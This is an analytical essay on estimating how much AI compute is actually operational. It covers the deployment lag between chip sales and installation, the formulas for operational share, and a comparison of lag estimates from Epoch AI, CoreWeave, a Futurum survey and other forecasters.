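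The largest buyers could afford to stockpile chips for a while. A stockpile worth one quarter of Nvidia's sales would have tied up about $37 billion at 2025 rates, while Herrera puts the combined 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at more than $700 billion. Smaller companies that borrow to buy their chips would come under pressure much sooner, because they would owe payments on equipment that earns nothing.

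Epoch AI's argument is therefore convincing against a huge backlog that has been growing for years, but much weaker against an extra quarter of waiting. That extra quarter accounts for the whole difference between the estimates of 16 million and 12 million working H100e at the end of 2025.

### What company accounts can reveal

Company accounts include unused chips, but seldom on a separate line, and where they appear depends on who holds them. Chips that Nvidia has made but not sold are part of its inventory, and their deployment lag has not begun. Epoch AI adjusts its estimates of chip production for such unsold stock, including chips that vendors could not sell because of export controls.

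A server maker's inventory includes AI chips, memory, other parts and finished servers. If Nvidia has booked the sale of the chips, the lag has already begun. A rise in inventory could therefore be an early sign of a backlog, but it could also mean that the company is filling a large order.

A cloud company normally records chips it intends to use as property and equipment, not as inventory, the word Nadella used. Until the chips enter service, their cost usually belongs under "construction in progress", an account that also includes unfinished buildings, electrical substations and cooling plant. If that account grows by $5 billion, the company may have bought many chips that it has nowhere to install. Or it may be putting up buildings on schedule for chips it has not yet bought, which would make a future backlog less likely.

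CoreWeave's accounts come closest to measuring how much hardware is waiting for buildings. Its infrastructure not yet in service reached $6.9 billion in autumn 2025, and the company blamed the rise on one late building. If all $6.9 billion had been spent on Blackwell chips at Epoch AI's estimated prices, it would have bought 160,000 to 210,000 of them, or about 3 percent of the computing power that vendors had sold worldwide. The true number was almost certainly lower, because a working cluster also needs servers, cables and network switches.

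Microsoft's figures for the quarter to June 2026 are less informative. It reported $41 billion of capital expenditure, of which roughly two-thirds, or $27 billion, was for short-lived assets, primarily GPUs and CPUs. The remaining $14 billion or so was for long-lived assets such as buildings. The total included $5.6 billion of finance leases, mostly for large data center sites, and higher component prices raised it without adding any chips. Even a perfect breakdown would show only what Microsoft acquired in those three months, not how much equipment was still waiting for buildings or power at the end of them.

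Accounting changes can also affect the spending total. In July 2026 Microsoft began assuming that its data centers last 25 years instead of 15, so it will class more of its future leases as operating leases, which do not count as capital expenditure. The Next Web had put Microsoft's 2026 spending near $190 billion. Two days later the company forecast about $175 billion and said its expectations were the same apart from the accounting change.

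Depreciation is a more promising clue, because a company normally starts to depreciate equipment when it is ready for use. SpaceX, which owns the AI laboratory xAI, reported GPU depreciation separately in the prospectus it filed in May 2026. According to Epoch AI, the filing shows that this depreciation rose by $1.673 billion in 2025. If SpaceX spreads the cost of a chip over six years, as Epoch AI assumes in a related calculation, it had about $10 billion more GPUs in service, on average, in 2025 than in 2024. If we also knew how much SpaceX had paid for GPUs by a given date, we could subtract the value of the GPUs in service to find the value of those not yet in use.

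The other AI costs in the same filing show why this is hard to do for most companies. Expenses for "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by about $1.85 billion in 2025. Epoch AI presumes that these expenses combine the rent SpaceX pays for other companies' chips with the running costs and depreciation of its own networks and buildings.

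## How is a lag turned into an estimate of working compute?

Company accounts rarely show how many chips are waiting for a building, so analysts apply an assumed lag to the total of chips sold:

*D(t) = S(t − L)*

Here *D(t)* is operational compute at time *t*, *S* is the running total of chips sold, and *L* is the deployment lag. If the lag is three months, operational compute on December 31 equals the total vendors had sold by September 30.

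If the total grows by a factor of *g* each year, then *L* years ago it was smaller by a factor of *g^L*. Dividing working chips by chips sold therefore gives:

*operational share = g^(−L)*

One quarter is 0.25 years, so at threefold annual growth a one-quarter lag gives a share of 3^(−0.25), or 76 percent. A two-quarter lag gives 3^(−0.5), or 58 percent. The table shows the share for other growth rates.

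| Yearly growth in chips sold | Lag of half a quarter | One quarter | Two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 2-fold | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| 2.5-fold | 89% | 80% | 63% |
| 3-fold | 87% | 76% | 58% |
| 4-fold | 84% | 71% | 50% |

At threefold annual growth, each extra week of lag lowers the estimate of working compute by about 2 percent. An estimate of 16 million H100e would fall by over 300,000 H100e with one extra week of lag, which is more than the capacity of xAI's Colossus 1 cluster.

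If growth slows, an error in the lag causes a smaller percentage error in the estimate of working compute, but the absolute error can still grow. Suppose the total grows 2.5-fold during 2026, from 20 million to 50 million H100e. Estimates based on a one-quarter and a two-quarter lag would then differ by about 8 million H100e, twice the difference a year earlier.

### Checking the formula against actual sales

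For past dates, the earlier total can come directly from sales estimates instead of the formula. In January 2026, Epoch AI published a table of its estimates for each type of chip in each quarter. The totals below for dates up to September 2025 are sums of its central estimates. The last row uses rounded figures that Epoch AI gave in May 2026.

| End of | Chips sold (million H100e) | Share working, one-quarter lag | Share working, two-quarter lag |
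|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6.9 | 72% | 53% |
| March 2025 | 9.6 | 72% | 52% |
| June 2025 | 12.6 | 76% | 54% |
| September 2025 | 16.5 | 76% | 58% |
| December 2025 | 20 | 80% | 60% |

The total roughly tripled in 2025, so the formula predicts 76 and 58 percent for December, slightly less than the 80 and 60 percent in the table. They differ partly because growth was uneven. With a one-quarter lag, only growth in the last three months counts, and the total rose from 16 million to 20 million in those months, a rate of 2.4-fold a year. Rounding also contributes, since it could move the 80 percent by four or five points either way.

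The *g* in the formula is the growth rate of total sales to date. It is easy to use the growth rate of quarterly sales by mistake, and the two can differ. According to Epoch AI, quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because of the 2023 surge, the total at the start of 2024 was still small relative to new sales, so it kept growing faster than quarterly sales did. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, and the shares for lags of one and two quarters will settle at 80 and 63 percent.

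Errors in the sales figures carry over into the estimate of working compute, whatever the lag. The January table counted 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. *Methodology* explains that Epoch AI later cut this to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed its own figure. The correction lowers the September 2025 total by roughly half a million H100e, to about 16 million, in line with the May figure. It hardly changes the operational share, because the number of chips sold and the number assumed to be running both fall.

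An analyst could also subtract the lag twice when counting Amazon's chips. If the 1.4 million chips that Amazon described as "landed" were already running, applying another quarter's lag would leave out working chips. On Epoch AI's rough delivery timeline, this would wrongly remove about 300,000 chips, or 200,000 H100e. That is only about 1 percent of the world total but a much larger share of Amazon's.

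The formula also does not account for chips that their owners have retired. Epoch AI does not subtract them either, but this makes little difference at present, because all the chips in the January table that vendors sold in 2022 amount to less than 2 percent of the September 2025 total. If chips last *T* years after their sale, the operational share becomes *g^(−L) − g^(−T)*. With threefold annual growth and a life of five years, the second term is 0.4 percent. With 1.5-fold growth it would be 13 percent, so retirements will matter much more if growth slows.

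### Google: starting from the chips a company owns

Epoch AI's estimate of Google's working compute at the end of 2025 accounts for uncertainty in both purchases and lag. It starts with 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 3.73 million H100e of TPUs, which together give a central estimate of 4.98 million H100e owned, with a 90 percent range of 4.25 to 5.85 million. Epoch AI multiplies this by an operational share of 0.69, with a range of 0.55 to 0.88, and gets 3.42 million H100e working, with a range of 2.62 to 4.55 million.

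The ranges come from a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their assumed distributions. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the median of the results as the central figure and the 5th to 95th percentiles as the range. Multiplying the two low figures would give 2.3 million, and multiplying the two high figures would give 5.1 million. The model's range is narrower because Google is unlikely to have both bought fewer chips than expected and installed them unusually slowly.

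Most of the uncertainty in Google's working total comes from the lag. If Google's purchases were known exactly, the range would be about 2.7 to 4.4 million, compared with about 2.9 to 4.0 million if the lag were known exactly instead.

Epoch AI's central share of 0.69 for Google in 2025 corresponds to a lag of 1.25 quarters, somewhat longer than the one quarter it describes as the middle of its assumed range of half a quarter to two quarters. Epoch AI converts the two ends of that range into shares of 0.87 and 0.55, then fits a lognormal distribution to the shares, which makes the median their geometric mean, 0.69. Because the share falls exponentially with the lag, the geometric mean of the two shares corresponds to the ordinary average of the two lags.

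This choice noticeably changes the estimate. Elsewhere in the same documentation, Epoch AI shifts Google's purchases back by exactly one quarter and gets about 4 million working H100e, some 600,000 more than its model's central estimate. The model's lag is about three weeks longer, which explains part of the difference, and rounding and uneven purchases may explain the rest. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI used a more direct method. It drew the lag at random and looked up how much compute Google had owned that much earlier, which gave a median working share of 0.71.

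Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that 1.72 million, or 74 percent, were working. This share is higher than Google's, even though the assumed lag is the same, because Meta's stock grew more slowly in 2025 (about 2.8-fold, against 3.7-fold for Google) and so a smaller part of it was new.

A better estimate of the lag would do little to narrow the estimate of Google DeepMind's working compute. Epoch AI assumes that Google Cloud takes half of Google's AI compute, and that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half. These shares would give DeepMind 46 percent of Google's working compute, or 1.58 million H100e, with a range of 1.01 to 2.55 million. Even if we knew that Google had exactly 3.42 million H100e working, uncertainty about DeepMind's share would leave a range of about 1.1 to 2.3 million.

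### OpenAI: starting from electrical power

OpenAI owns almost none of the chips it uses, so there is no purchase total to shift back in time. But it has disclosed that its computing capacity used 0.6 gigawatts of power at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI interprets these figures as capacity already in use, so it does not discount them for uninstalled chips. The lag matters here only because it affects which chips were using that power.

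Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 500 systems and found that performance had doubled every nine months since 2019, while power needs doubled every year. Performance per watt therefore rose by about 26 percent a year. The gain from one Nvidia generation to the next can be larger. On Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of IT power runs about 690 H100e of Hopper chips or 1,210 H100e of GB200s.

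Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added in a year matches the mix Nvidia sold in that year, shifted by the lag. It divides the added power among chip types in proportion to the total power each type needs. In its simplified example, Nvidia sells a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million A100s, the previous generation, that need 1,000 watts each. H100s account for 60 percent of the power, so if OpenAI added 100 megawatts, Epoch AI assigns 60 megawatts to H100s and 40 to A100s.

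If the lag were longer, more of the 1.3 gigawatts that OpenAI added in 2025 would have run Hopper chips from 2024 rather than Blackwell chips, and the same power would have supplied less computing. For each tenth of that power that ran Hopper chips instead of GB200s, OpenAI's total would be about 68,000 H100e lower.

The central estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. According to Epoch AI, uncertainty about the lag alone can lower this estimate by 17 percent or raise it by 16 percent. Even a very long lag could not change it much more, because OpenAI's disclosed power of 1.9 gigawatts limits the possible range. That power would support about 1.3 million H100e if all of it ran H100s, or about 2.3 million if all of it ran GB200s.

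The length of the lag barely changes OpenAI's estimated share of the world's working compute, provided that OpenAI's suppliers install chips about as fast as everyone else. A longer lag lowers both the world total and the estimate of OpenAI's own compute. If we match the low end of the OpenAI adjustment to a two-quarter lag, OpenAI has about 1.4 million of the world's 12 million H100e, or 12 percent. With a one-quarter lag, it has 1.74 million of 16 million, or 11 percent.

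Estimating compute from spending provides a check that does not depend on the lag. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of the year, divides it by the likely rental price, and gets 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. But the range of 1.14 to 2.41 million is too wide to show which lag is right. For the end of 2024, the two estimates are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

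Epoch AI gives a 10 percent chance that the power OpenAI disclosed was for whole facilities, including cooling. In that case OpenAI would have had only a little over 1 million H100e, and misreading the power figure would have caused a larger error than any plausible mistake about the lag.

Epoch AI bases its estimate for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, mainly on what it knows about the company's two Colossus sites, so it needs neither a sales total nor a deployment lag. The main doubt is whether part of a second block of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 was running by December 31. The table compares the four companies' figures for the end of 2025.

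| Company | Main evidence | What the lag does | Working compute (million H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Chips bought | Leaves out recent purchases | 3.42 | 2.62–4.55 |
| Meta | Chips bought | Leaves out recent purchases | 1.72 | 1.31–2.29 |
| OpenAI | Disclosed power | Changes the assumed mix of chips | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| SpaceXAI | Known data centers | Nothing | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

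The top of SpaceXAI's range is about a third higher than the bottom, compared with about three-quarters higher for the other three. Direct evidence about particular buildings is clearly better where it exists, but few companies have nearly all their chips at two well-documented sites.

### When some chips wait longer than others

So far every chip has had the same lag, which is plainly false. Epoch AI gives an extreme example, in which two-thirds of chips wait in storage for a year and the rest start work almost immediately. Suppose the total triples every year. A third of all chips ever sold are then more than a year old. All the fast-starting chips are working, and so is a third of the slow-starting ones:

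*1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, or 56 percent*

An analyst who applied the typical lag of one year to every chip would estimate that only 33 percent of the compute was working. Using the average lag of eight months would be better but still give only 48 percent.

The same reasoning works for any mixture of lags. Suppose a fraction *p₁* of chips has a lag of *L₁*, a fraction *p₂* has a lag of *L₂*, and so on, and these fractions stay the same over time. At time *t*, the working chips in the first group number *p₁S(t − L₁)*. Adding up the groups and dividing by all chips sold gives:

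*operational share = p₁g^(−L₁) + p₂g^(−L₂) + …*

The operational share is the average of *g^(−L)* over all chips. For a continuous spread of lags with density *f(L)*, this average is the integral *∫ f(L) g^(−L) dL*. The average should be weighted by computing power, since one late GB200 reduces the total as much as two and a half late H100s.

This average is never lower than the share calculated from the average lag. Each extra week of lag removes fewer chips from the working total than the previous one, because vendors sold fewer chips in earlier weeks. Chips that start sooner than average therefore add more to the total than chips that start later by the same amount take away.

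Small variations in the lag between chips hardly change the estimate if the average stays the same. If half the chips take two months and half take four, 76.3 percent are operational at threefold annual growth, compared with 76.0 percent if they all take three months.

A minority of very late chips matters more, and it can make the estimate too high, the opposite of the error in Epoch AI's example. If four-fifths of chips take one quarter to become operational and the remaining fifth take three quarters because their buildings are late, the operational share is 70 percent. An analyst who applied the typical lag of one quarter to all chips would get 76 percent, overcounting by about 1.3 million H100e out of 20 million. This pattern seems more realistic than two-thirds of all chips waiting a year, because most installations probably take roughly the usual time while a few are badly delayed.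 If so, using the typical lag will usually overstate the working total.

The same calculation works for differences between owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Suppose total compute triples each year. If those five needed one quarter to get chips working and everyone else needed two, about 71 percent of all compute would be working. If they needed two quarters and everyone else one, it would be 63 percent. Information about the lag at the five largest owners is therefore much more useful than the same information about smaller companies such as CoreWeave, although CoreWeave has said more about its installation times.

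This variation among chips is different from uncertainty about the typical lag. Epoch AI assumes a range of 0.5 to 2 quarters because it does not know the typical lag, and each run of its model applies one value to all of a company's chips. Someone who read the range as a spread of lags among chips would average over it and get a single operational share, which would hide the uncertainty. The distinction also matters when experts give different ranges, because they may disagree about the typical lag or may be describing different chips.

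### When the lag changes over time

A constant lag delays growth in working compute without changing its rate. With a lag of *L*, a year's growth in working compute is *S(t + 1 − L) ÷ S(t − L)*, which is the growth in sales *L* earlier. We can therefore know the growth rate fairly well while being badly wrong about the level. In Epoch AI's January 2026 table, the total grew 3.3-fold in the year to September 2025 and 3.5-fold in the year to June. These are the growth rates of working compute over 2025 if the lag is one quarter or two quarters, respectively. They are much closer together than the levels, which differ by about 25%.

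If the lag changes during the year from *L₀* to *L₁*, the growth of working compute becomes:

*g^(1 − (L₁ − L₀))*

Suppose chip sales triple every year, and over one year the lag lengthens from one quarter to two. Working compute then grows by 3^0.75, or about 2.3-fold, that year. Someone watching only the data centers might conclude that chip production had slowed sharply, even though sales were still tripling. If the lag shortened by a quarter instead, working compute would grow by 3^1.25, or about 3.9-fold, and the same observer might conclude that production had surged.

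Such a change in growth is temporary. Once the lag settles at two quarters, working compute grows threefold a year again. But unless the lag shortens again, working compute stays 24 percent below the level it would have reached with the shorter lag.

The GB200's overheating problems in early 2025 illustrate how large these effects can be. A one-quarter lag implies that 76 percent of all compute sold was working at the end of June 2025. In Epoch AI's table, the Blackwell chips that Nvidia sold between January and March total 1.3 million H100e. If all of them had needed an extra quarter, the operational share in June would have been 66 percent. This probably overstates the effect, since the delays reportedly affected many deployments but not all.

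If the lag then returned to one quarter by the end of September, working compute would have grown by 53 percent in three months, from 8.3 million to 12.6 million H100e, while chips sold grew by 31 percent. An analyst who assumed a constant lag would miss both the spring shortfall and the summer catch-up.

Comparing the growth of working systems with the growth of chip sales could, in principle, show whether the lag is changing. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of large systems doubled every nine months, which is equivalent to 2.5-fold growth a year, the same as the growth in quarterly chip sales since 2024. These matching rates don't establish that the lag has been stable, because the study didn't measure the world's total performance and its data cover a different period, 2019 to 2025. The comparison could easily miss a change of a quarter or two in the lag.

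### From operational to effective compute

Two more factors turn operational compute into effective compute:

*effective compute = operational compute × availability × utilization*

Availability is the share of time when the chips work and no fault elsewhere is holding them up. Utilization is the share of peak output they deliver during that time, which idle hours and inefficient software reduce. Epoch AI's operational figures leave utilization out.

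Failures do far more damage to a large training job than to most other work. Suppose each chip, together with its share of the server and network, fails once in ten years on average. In a job that uses 10,000 chips, something will fail about every nine hours. If each failure stops the whole job for an hour, including the time needed to redo work since the last saved copy, the job makes progress about 90 percent of the time. With 50,000 chips, something fails about every 1.75 hours, and the job makes progress only 64 percent of the time.

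These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why effective compute grows more slowly than the number of chips in a training job. Engineers can reduce the loss by saving the job's progress more often, restarting faster and keeping spare servers ready, though spares such as the reserve tray in a GB200 rack take chips out of regular use. Failures do less damage in a cluster that answers users' questions, because a failed server usually removes only its own share of the capacity.

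Utilization is harder to judge from outside. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train its most advanced models, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000, according to Epoch AI. The other chips could have been running experiments or smaller jobs, so this doesn't show that two-thirds of the cluster was idle.

Rental spending is no better as a measure, because a customer on a long contract also pays for idle hours. Power use is not conclusive either, because a chip also uses electricity while it waits for data from memory or other chips.

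Suppose availability is 95 percent and utilization is 40 percent. The 16 million H100e working at the end of 2025 would then deliver as much computing as 6.1 million H100s running at peak speed without a break. No real H100 runs like that, so the 6.1 million figure is not comparable to an ordinary count of chips. If two companies have the same availability and utilization, both factors cancel out, and comparing their operational compute is enough.

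A change in utilization can matter as much as a change in the lag. Raising utilization from 35 to 40 percent adds 14 percent to effective compute. At threefold annual growth, a company would have to cut its deployment lag by about six weeks to gain as much.

Analysts also have to avoid counting the same delay twice. A server that fails its acceptance tests is still within the deployment lag, while one that passes and breaks down a month later reduces availability. CoreWeave's three months run until "monetization", so an analyst who uses that figure as the lag and also subtracts idle time may subtract some of the waiting twice.

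The H100e would still be a limited measure even with perfect figures for availability and utilization. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold a year, while capacity for 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold. This implies that the average H100e became about 77 percent more useful each year for agents, whose work also depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips.

It also means that a given lag holds back a larger share of the capacity for running agents than of computing power in general. If those growth rates apply to all chips sold to date, a one-quarter lag leaves 79 percent of 8-bit computing capacity working but only 68 percent of the capacity for running agents. A two-quarter lag leaves 62 and 47 percent. The chips still waiting for installation are mostly the newest, which are the best at running agents.

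## Where do published estimates of the lag come from?

The one-quarter and two-quarter lags in the calculations so far come from Epoch AI, which drew on one company's disclosures and its own judgment. Most other published figures measure different intervals, and some well-known forecasts leave the lag out.

### How Epoch AI chose its range

In May 2026, Epoch AI based these two scenarios on "typical installation periods for AI clouds like CoreWeave". It cited no such company other than CoreWeave, whose installation period was three months and later "within weeks".

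By September, Epoch AI had replaced the two scenarios with a probability distribution for the lag, with a median of about one quarter and a 90 percent range of half a quarter to two quarters. CoreWeave was still the only source of installation times.

Epoch AI does not derive either end of the range from data, but both are consistent with what CoreWeave has disclosed. The low end, half a quarter, is six and a half weeks, which would fit a complete rack that goes straight to a cloud company that can install it "within weeks". The high end, two quarters, would cover CoreWeave's original three months plus another three for assembly, shipping and delays.

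The median of one quarter is not a separate finding, because it follows from the two ends. As with the operational shares, it is their geometric mean:

*√(0.5 × 2) = 1 quarter*

Epoch AI's judgment of how long the lag could plausibly be also affects its central estimate. If it had set the upper end at three quarters, the median would have been √(0.5 × 3), or 1.22 quarters, which is nearly three weeks longer. At threefold annual growth, that would lower the operational share from 76 to 71 percent and reduce the working total for the end of 2025 by about 1 million H100e.

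The distribution implies about a one in six chance that the typical lag is under two months, and a one in four chance that it is over four months. Epoch AI is therefore much less sure of "one quarter" than someone who saw only the median might think.

It isn't clear whether anyone outside Epoch AI helped set the range. Epoch AI says it talked to TPU experts to estimate which TPUs Google was buying, but it doesn't mention talking to experts about the lag.

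Measuring the lag directly would require a nearly complete list of working chips. Pilz and colleagues compared the systems they could confirm were operating with estimates of how many chips of each type existed. For the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, they found none of the roughly 1 million produced. Those chips were very unlikely to all be idle, so the gap mostly reflects data centers missing from public records. Their dataset also lists planned systems with another 920,000 H100s. Some of those chips may already have been made and been waiting for installation, but the dataset does not show how many.

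### What Futurum's survey measured

The largest set of answers to a similar question comes from Futurum Group's *62% of Data Center Semiconductor Buyers Take 4 or More Months* (2026), a press release about a survey of 824 people who make decisions about data center chips. In the first quarter of 2026, respondents from businesses that use AI, "AI consumers" and data center operators around the world reported how long a new cluster of AI chips took to get from purchase to its "first production token". A token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and a production token is presumably one generated for real use rather than in a test.

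| Purchase to first production token | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Under 2 months | 6.2% |
| 2 to 4 months | 32.0% |
| 4 to 6 months | 38.5% |
| 6 to 9 months | 16.4% |
| 9 to 12 months | 4.4% |
| 12 months or more | 2.5% |

Futurum does not give the share for two to four months. The 32 percent here is what remains after subtracting the other shares from 100 percent, assuming everyone chose one of the brackets.

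The median can be estimated from these brackets. About 38.2 percent of answers were under four months, so the median lies another 11.8 points into the next bracket, which holds 38.5 points and is two months wide. If answers are spread evenly within that bracket, the median is:

*4 + 2 × (11.8 ÷ 38.5) = 4.6 months*

If some of the 32 percent had actually answered "don't know", the median would be higher, but it would still fall between four and six months.

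The 4.6-month figure is about one and a half times Epoch AI's central estimate, but the two intervals start and end at different points. "Purchase" may mean placing an order, in which case the 4.6 months include the wait for the vendor to deliver, which can be long. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes very roughly half a year, and gives the example of Meta, which needed six months to add 10,000 A100s to a cluster.

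The difference can also go the other way. A bank that buys finished servers from Dell may do so weeks after Nvidia booked the sale of the chips inside them, so its answer would leave out the time the chips spent at the server maker.

The survey's end point is usually later than Epoch AI's. Brendan Burke, who leads Futurum's semiconductor research, attributes the delay mainly to software. Buyers have to get a new chip's software working reliably, check the small programs that carry out its calculations and connect the chip to their existing systems. Much of this can happen after the chips are installed and available, which is when the deployment lag ends. But a first token needs only part of a cluster, so a large buyer could produce one while technicians were still installing the remaining racks.

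The respondents also poorly represent the owners of most AI chips. The survey counts each buyer equally, whether it has 200 chips or 200,000, but five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute. A business installing its first cluster probably takes longer than Microsoft or Google, so the typical lag in the survey may not apply to most chips.

Futurum does not explain in the release how it found its 824 respondents. If they were chosen at random, sampling error would be only about three percentage points. Futurum also gives the 61.8 percent who needed four months or more as a share of "compute decision makers", who may be only some of the 824.

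Answers to another question in the same survey raise doubts about how well respondents knew their own figures. More than half put their annual output at 51 trillion tokens or more. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) cites Sam Altman's February 2024 statement that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day, or roughly 50 trillion tokens a year. It is hard to believe that hundreds of chip buyers each work somewhere that produces as much text as OpenAI did then, even though AI use has grown enormously since and several respondents may work for the same large company. Many of them were probably guessing. The survey therefore deserves less weight than its size suggests, although respondents may remember how long an installation took better than they know their token counts.

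Futurum also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells subscriptions to the full report and to a data service on data center chips, and it advises technology companies and helps them promote research. Burke advises chip vendors, who are potential Futurum clients, to invest in software and customer support. This interest may affect which percentages Futurum puts in the headline, though it doesn't make them wrong.

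### Informal estimates

In *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, written at the end of 2025, software developer and blogger Martin Alderson guesses that a chip takes at least a month to come online after TSMC finishes it, "in absolutely ideal conditions". Going from a powered-on chip to a finished training run probably takes at least another six months. Alderson concludes that the models available at the time reflected the computing power of about a year earlier.

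Only the first of these three periods resembles the deployment lag, though it starts somewhat earlier, when the chip is finished rather than sold. Alderson offers the month as a minimum under ideal conditions, which few chips meet, so it is compatible with Epoch AI's longer low end of six and a half weeks. Alderson gives no data for the month and relies on reports and rumors for the problems with the GB200.

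Alderson's totals don't account for the lag, although the essay discusses it a few paragraphs later. The totals start from Morgan Stanley's figures for TSMC's packaging capacity, and Alderson calls the running sum "cumulative installs" even though it includes chips that TSMC has only just packaged.

Epoch AI separately estimates the time before a sale, which matters to anyone who starts from factory data, as Alderson does. It assumes that a vendor sells a chip about 10 weeks after TSMC completes the wafer (range 8 to 14) and about 8 weeks after packaging begins (range 6 to 10). Adding a deployment lag of one quarter gives about 23 weeks from finished wafer to working chip.

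Some chips take far longer to sell. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers waiting for export approval.

Nvidia told investors in May 2023 that its "delivery to operation is measured in weeks", but that customers who were "not proficient at it" could need months, according to a call transcript on CapEdge, a website for company filings. Nvidia had an incentive to make installation sound quick, and the air-cooled servers it was selling in 2023 were easier to install than a GB200 rack. Still, the remark supports the idea that experienced buyers have much shorter lags than the businesses that dominate Futurum's survey.

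Other analysts track the stages but don't publish a simple duration. Creative Strategies' *Counting Real AI Capacity* lists fourteen "gates" between ordering a GPU and having billable compute, most of which involve the buildings and operations around the chip. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* sorts each owner's Nvidia GPUs into deployed, installing and announced.

Counting the GPUs being installed could become a good way to estimate the lag. If 600,000 were being installed at any time and 200,000 more arrived each month, the average installation would take about three months. The method works only if the counts cover nearly all chips and always treat a chip as "installing" from delivery, so that chips in a warehouse are included.

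### Does the AI 2027 forecast include a lag?

Dean's forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The forecast includes a table of the chips produced each year and the "cumulative H100e available" at year's end. Dean does not mention a deployment lag, so "available" could mean either produced or working.

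The arithmetic suggests that the table's figure of 100 million H100e refers to chips produced. Dean assumes that 2 million H100e existed before 2023 and that the world then makes 2, 5, 11, 25 and 60 million in the five years to 2027, for a total of 105 million. Dean also assumes that chips last roughly four years, which would retire the 4 million made before 2024 and leave 101 million, close to the table's figure.

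A one-quarter lag would have removed at least another 15 million, because at least a quarter of the 60 million chips made in 2027 would have come in the last three months. The figures for 2026 match less closely, since production minus retirements gives 43 million and the table has 40 million. A one-quarter lag would have removed at least 6 million, so rounding is a more likely explanation for the 3 million difference than a lag.

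Dean does allow for the time a new generation of chips takes to spread. Dean expects Nvidia's Rubin chips to enter mass production in late 2026 and reach peak use in 2027 and 2028. This delay affects which chips AI companies use in a given year, but it doesn't reduce the total.

Dean's totals are therefore best compared with estimates of chips sold, not of working compute. Dean's figure for the end of 2025 is 18 million, while Epoch AI's is 16 million working H100e, and the two differ partly because Dean's leaves out the lag.

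### The estimates side by side

The table includes lead times and pre-sale intervals because people often quote them as "the lag".

| Source | Start | End | Population | Evidence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Vendor books revenue | Available in a data center | AI chips in general | CoreWeave's disclosures and judgment | 0.5 to 2 quarters, median about 1 |
| CoreWeave | Delivery | Revenue | Its own hardware | Company statements | About 3 months, later "within weeks" |
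| Nvidia, via CapEdge | Delivery | Operation | Nvidia systems in 2023 | Company statement | Weeks, or months for inexperienced customers |
| Futurum Group | Purchase | First production token | Chip buyers and data center operators | Survey | Median about 4.6 months |
| Alderson | TSMC finishes the chip | Online | AI chips in ideal conditions | Personal estimate | At least 1 month |
| Alderson | Powered on | Training run finished | Chips used for training | Personal estimate | At least 6 months |
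| Epoch AI | Packaging begins | Sale | Four large chip designers | Industry sources | 8 weeks, range 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | Start of GPU purchase | Purchase complete | Orders of tens of thousands of GPUs | Meta's example and analysts' reports | About half a year |
| Dean | Chip produced | "Available" | All AI chips | None given | No stated lag |

Only Epoch AI's first figure measures time between the same start and end points as the deployment lag. CoreWeave's figure comes closest among the others, but Epoch AI used it to choose the range it gives as its first figure, so it isn't an independent check.

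### How the sources depend on one another

The people who publish these estimates review each other's work. Konstantin Pilz, lead author of the supercomputer study, gave feedback on Dean's forecast and on Epoch AI's May essay, and Dean also gave feedback on the essay. This probably caught mistakes, but an assumption that seemed reasonable to one small group could pass through several publications unchallenged. A reviewer thanked in a long report may not have considered the lag at all.

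They also share data. Dean took the trend in chip efficiency from Epoch AI and used market research firm Omdia's estimates of spending on AI servers. Epoch AI has consulted Omdia's figures for Amazon's chips. Both Epoch AI and Alderson used Morgan Stanley's figures on TSMC's packaging.

Epoch AI relies especially on SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's chip research firm, which sells detailed industry models to subscribers. Epoch uses the firm's work on chip prices, rental rates, Amazon's production, and how Google and Meta divide their computing power internally.

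A published estimate can depend heavily on one analyst's work. SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would produce 653,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025, while investment research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 and Bloomberg reported about 300,000. Epoch AI adopted about 600,000 because it found SemiAnalysis's work more detailed and expert. That may well be right, but a second forecaster who bought the same model would agree with Epoch AI without adding any evidence. Epoch AI also notes that these third-party figures could describe either chips sold or chips deployed, so an analyst does not know whether to adjust them for the lag.

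Forecasts can also omit the lag because the work they build on omits it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, draws heavily on Dean's work. The AI Futures Project had projected 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, and Europe 2031 assumes slower growth, reaching about 370 gigawatts by 2031. An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast was based on an AI Futures Project update that had not yet been published.

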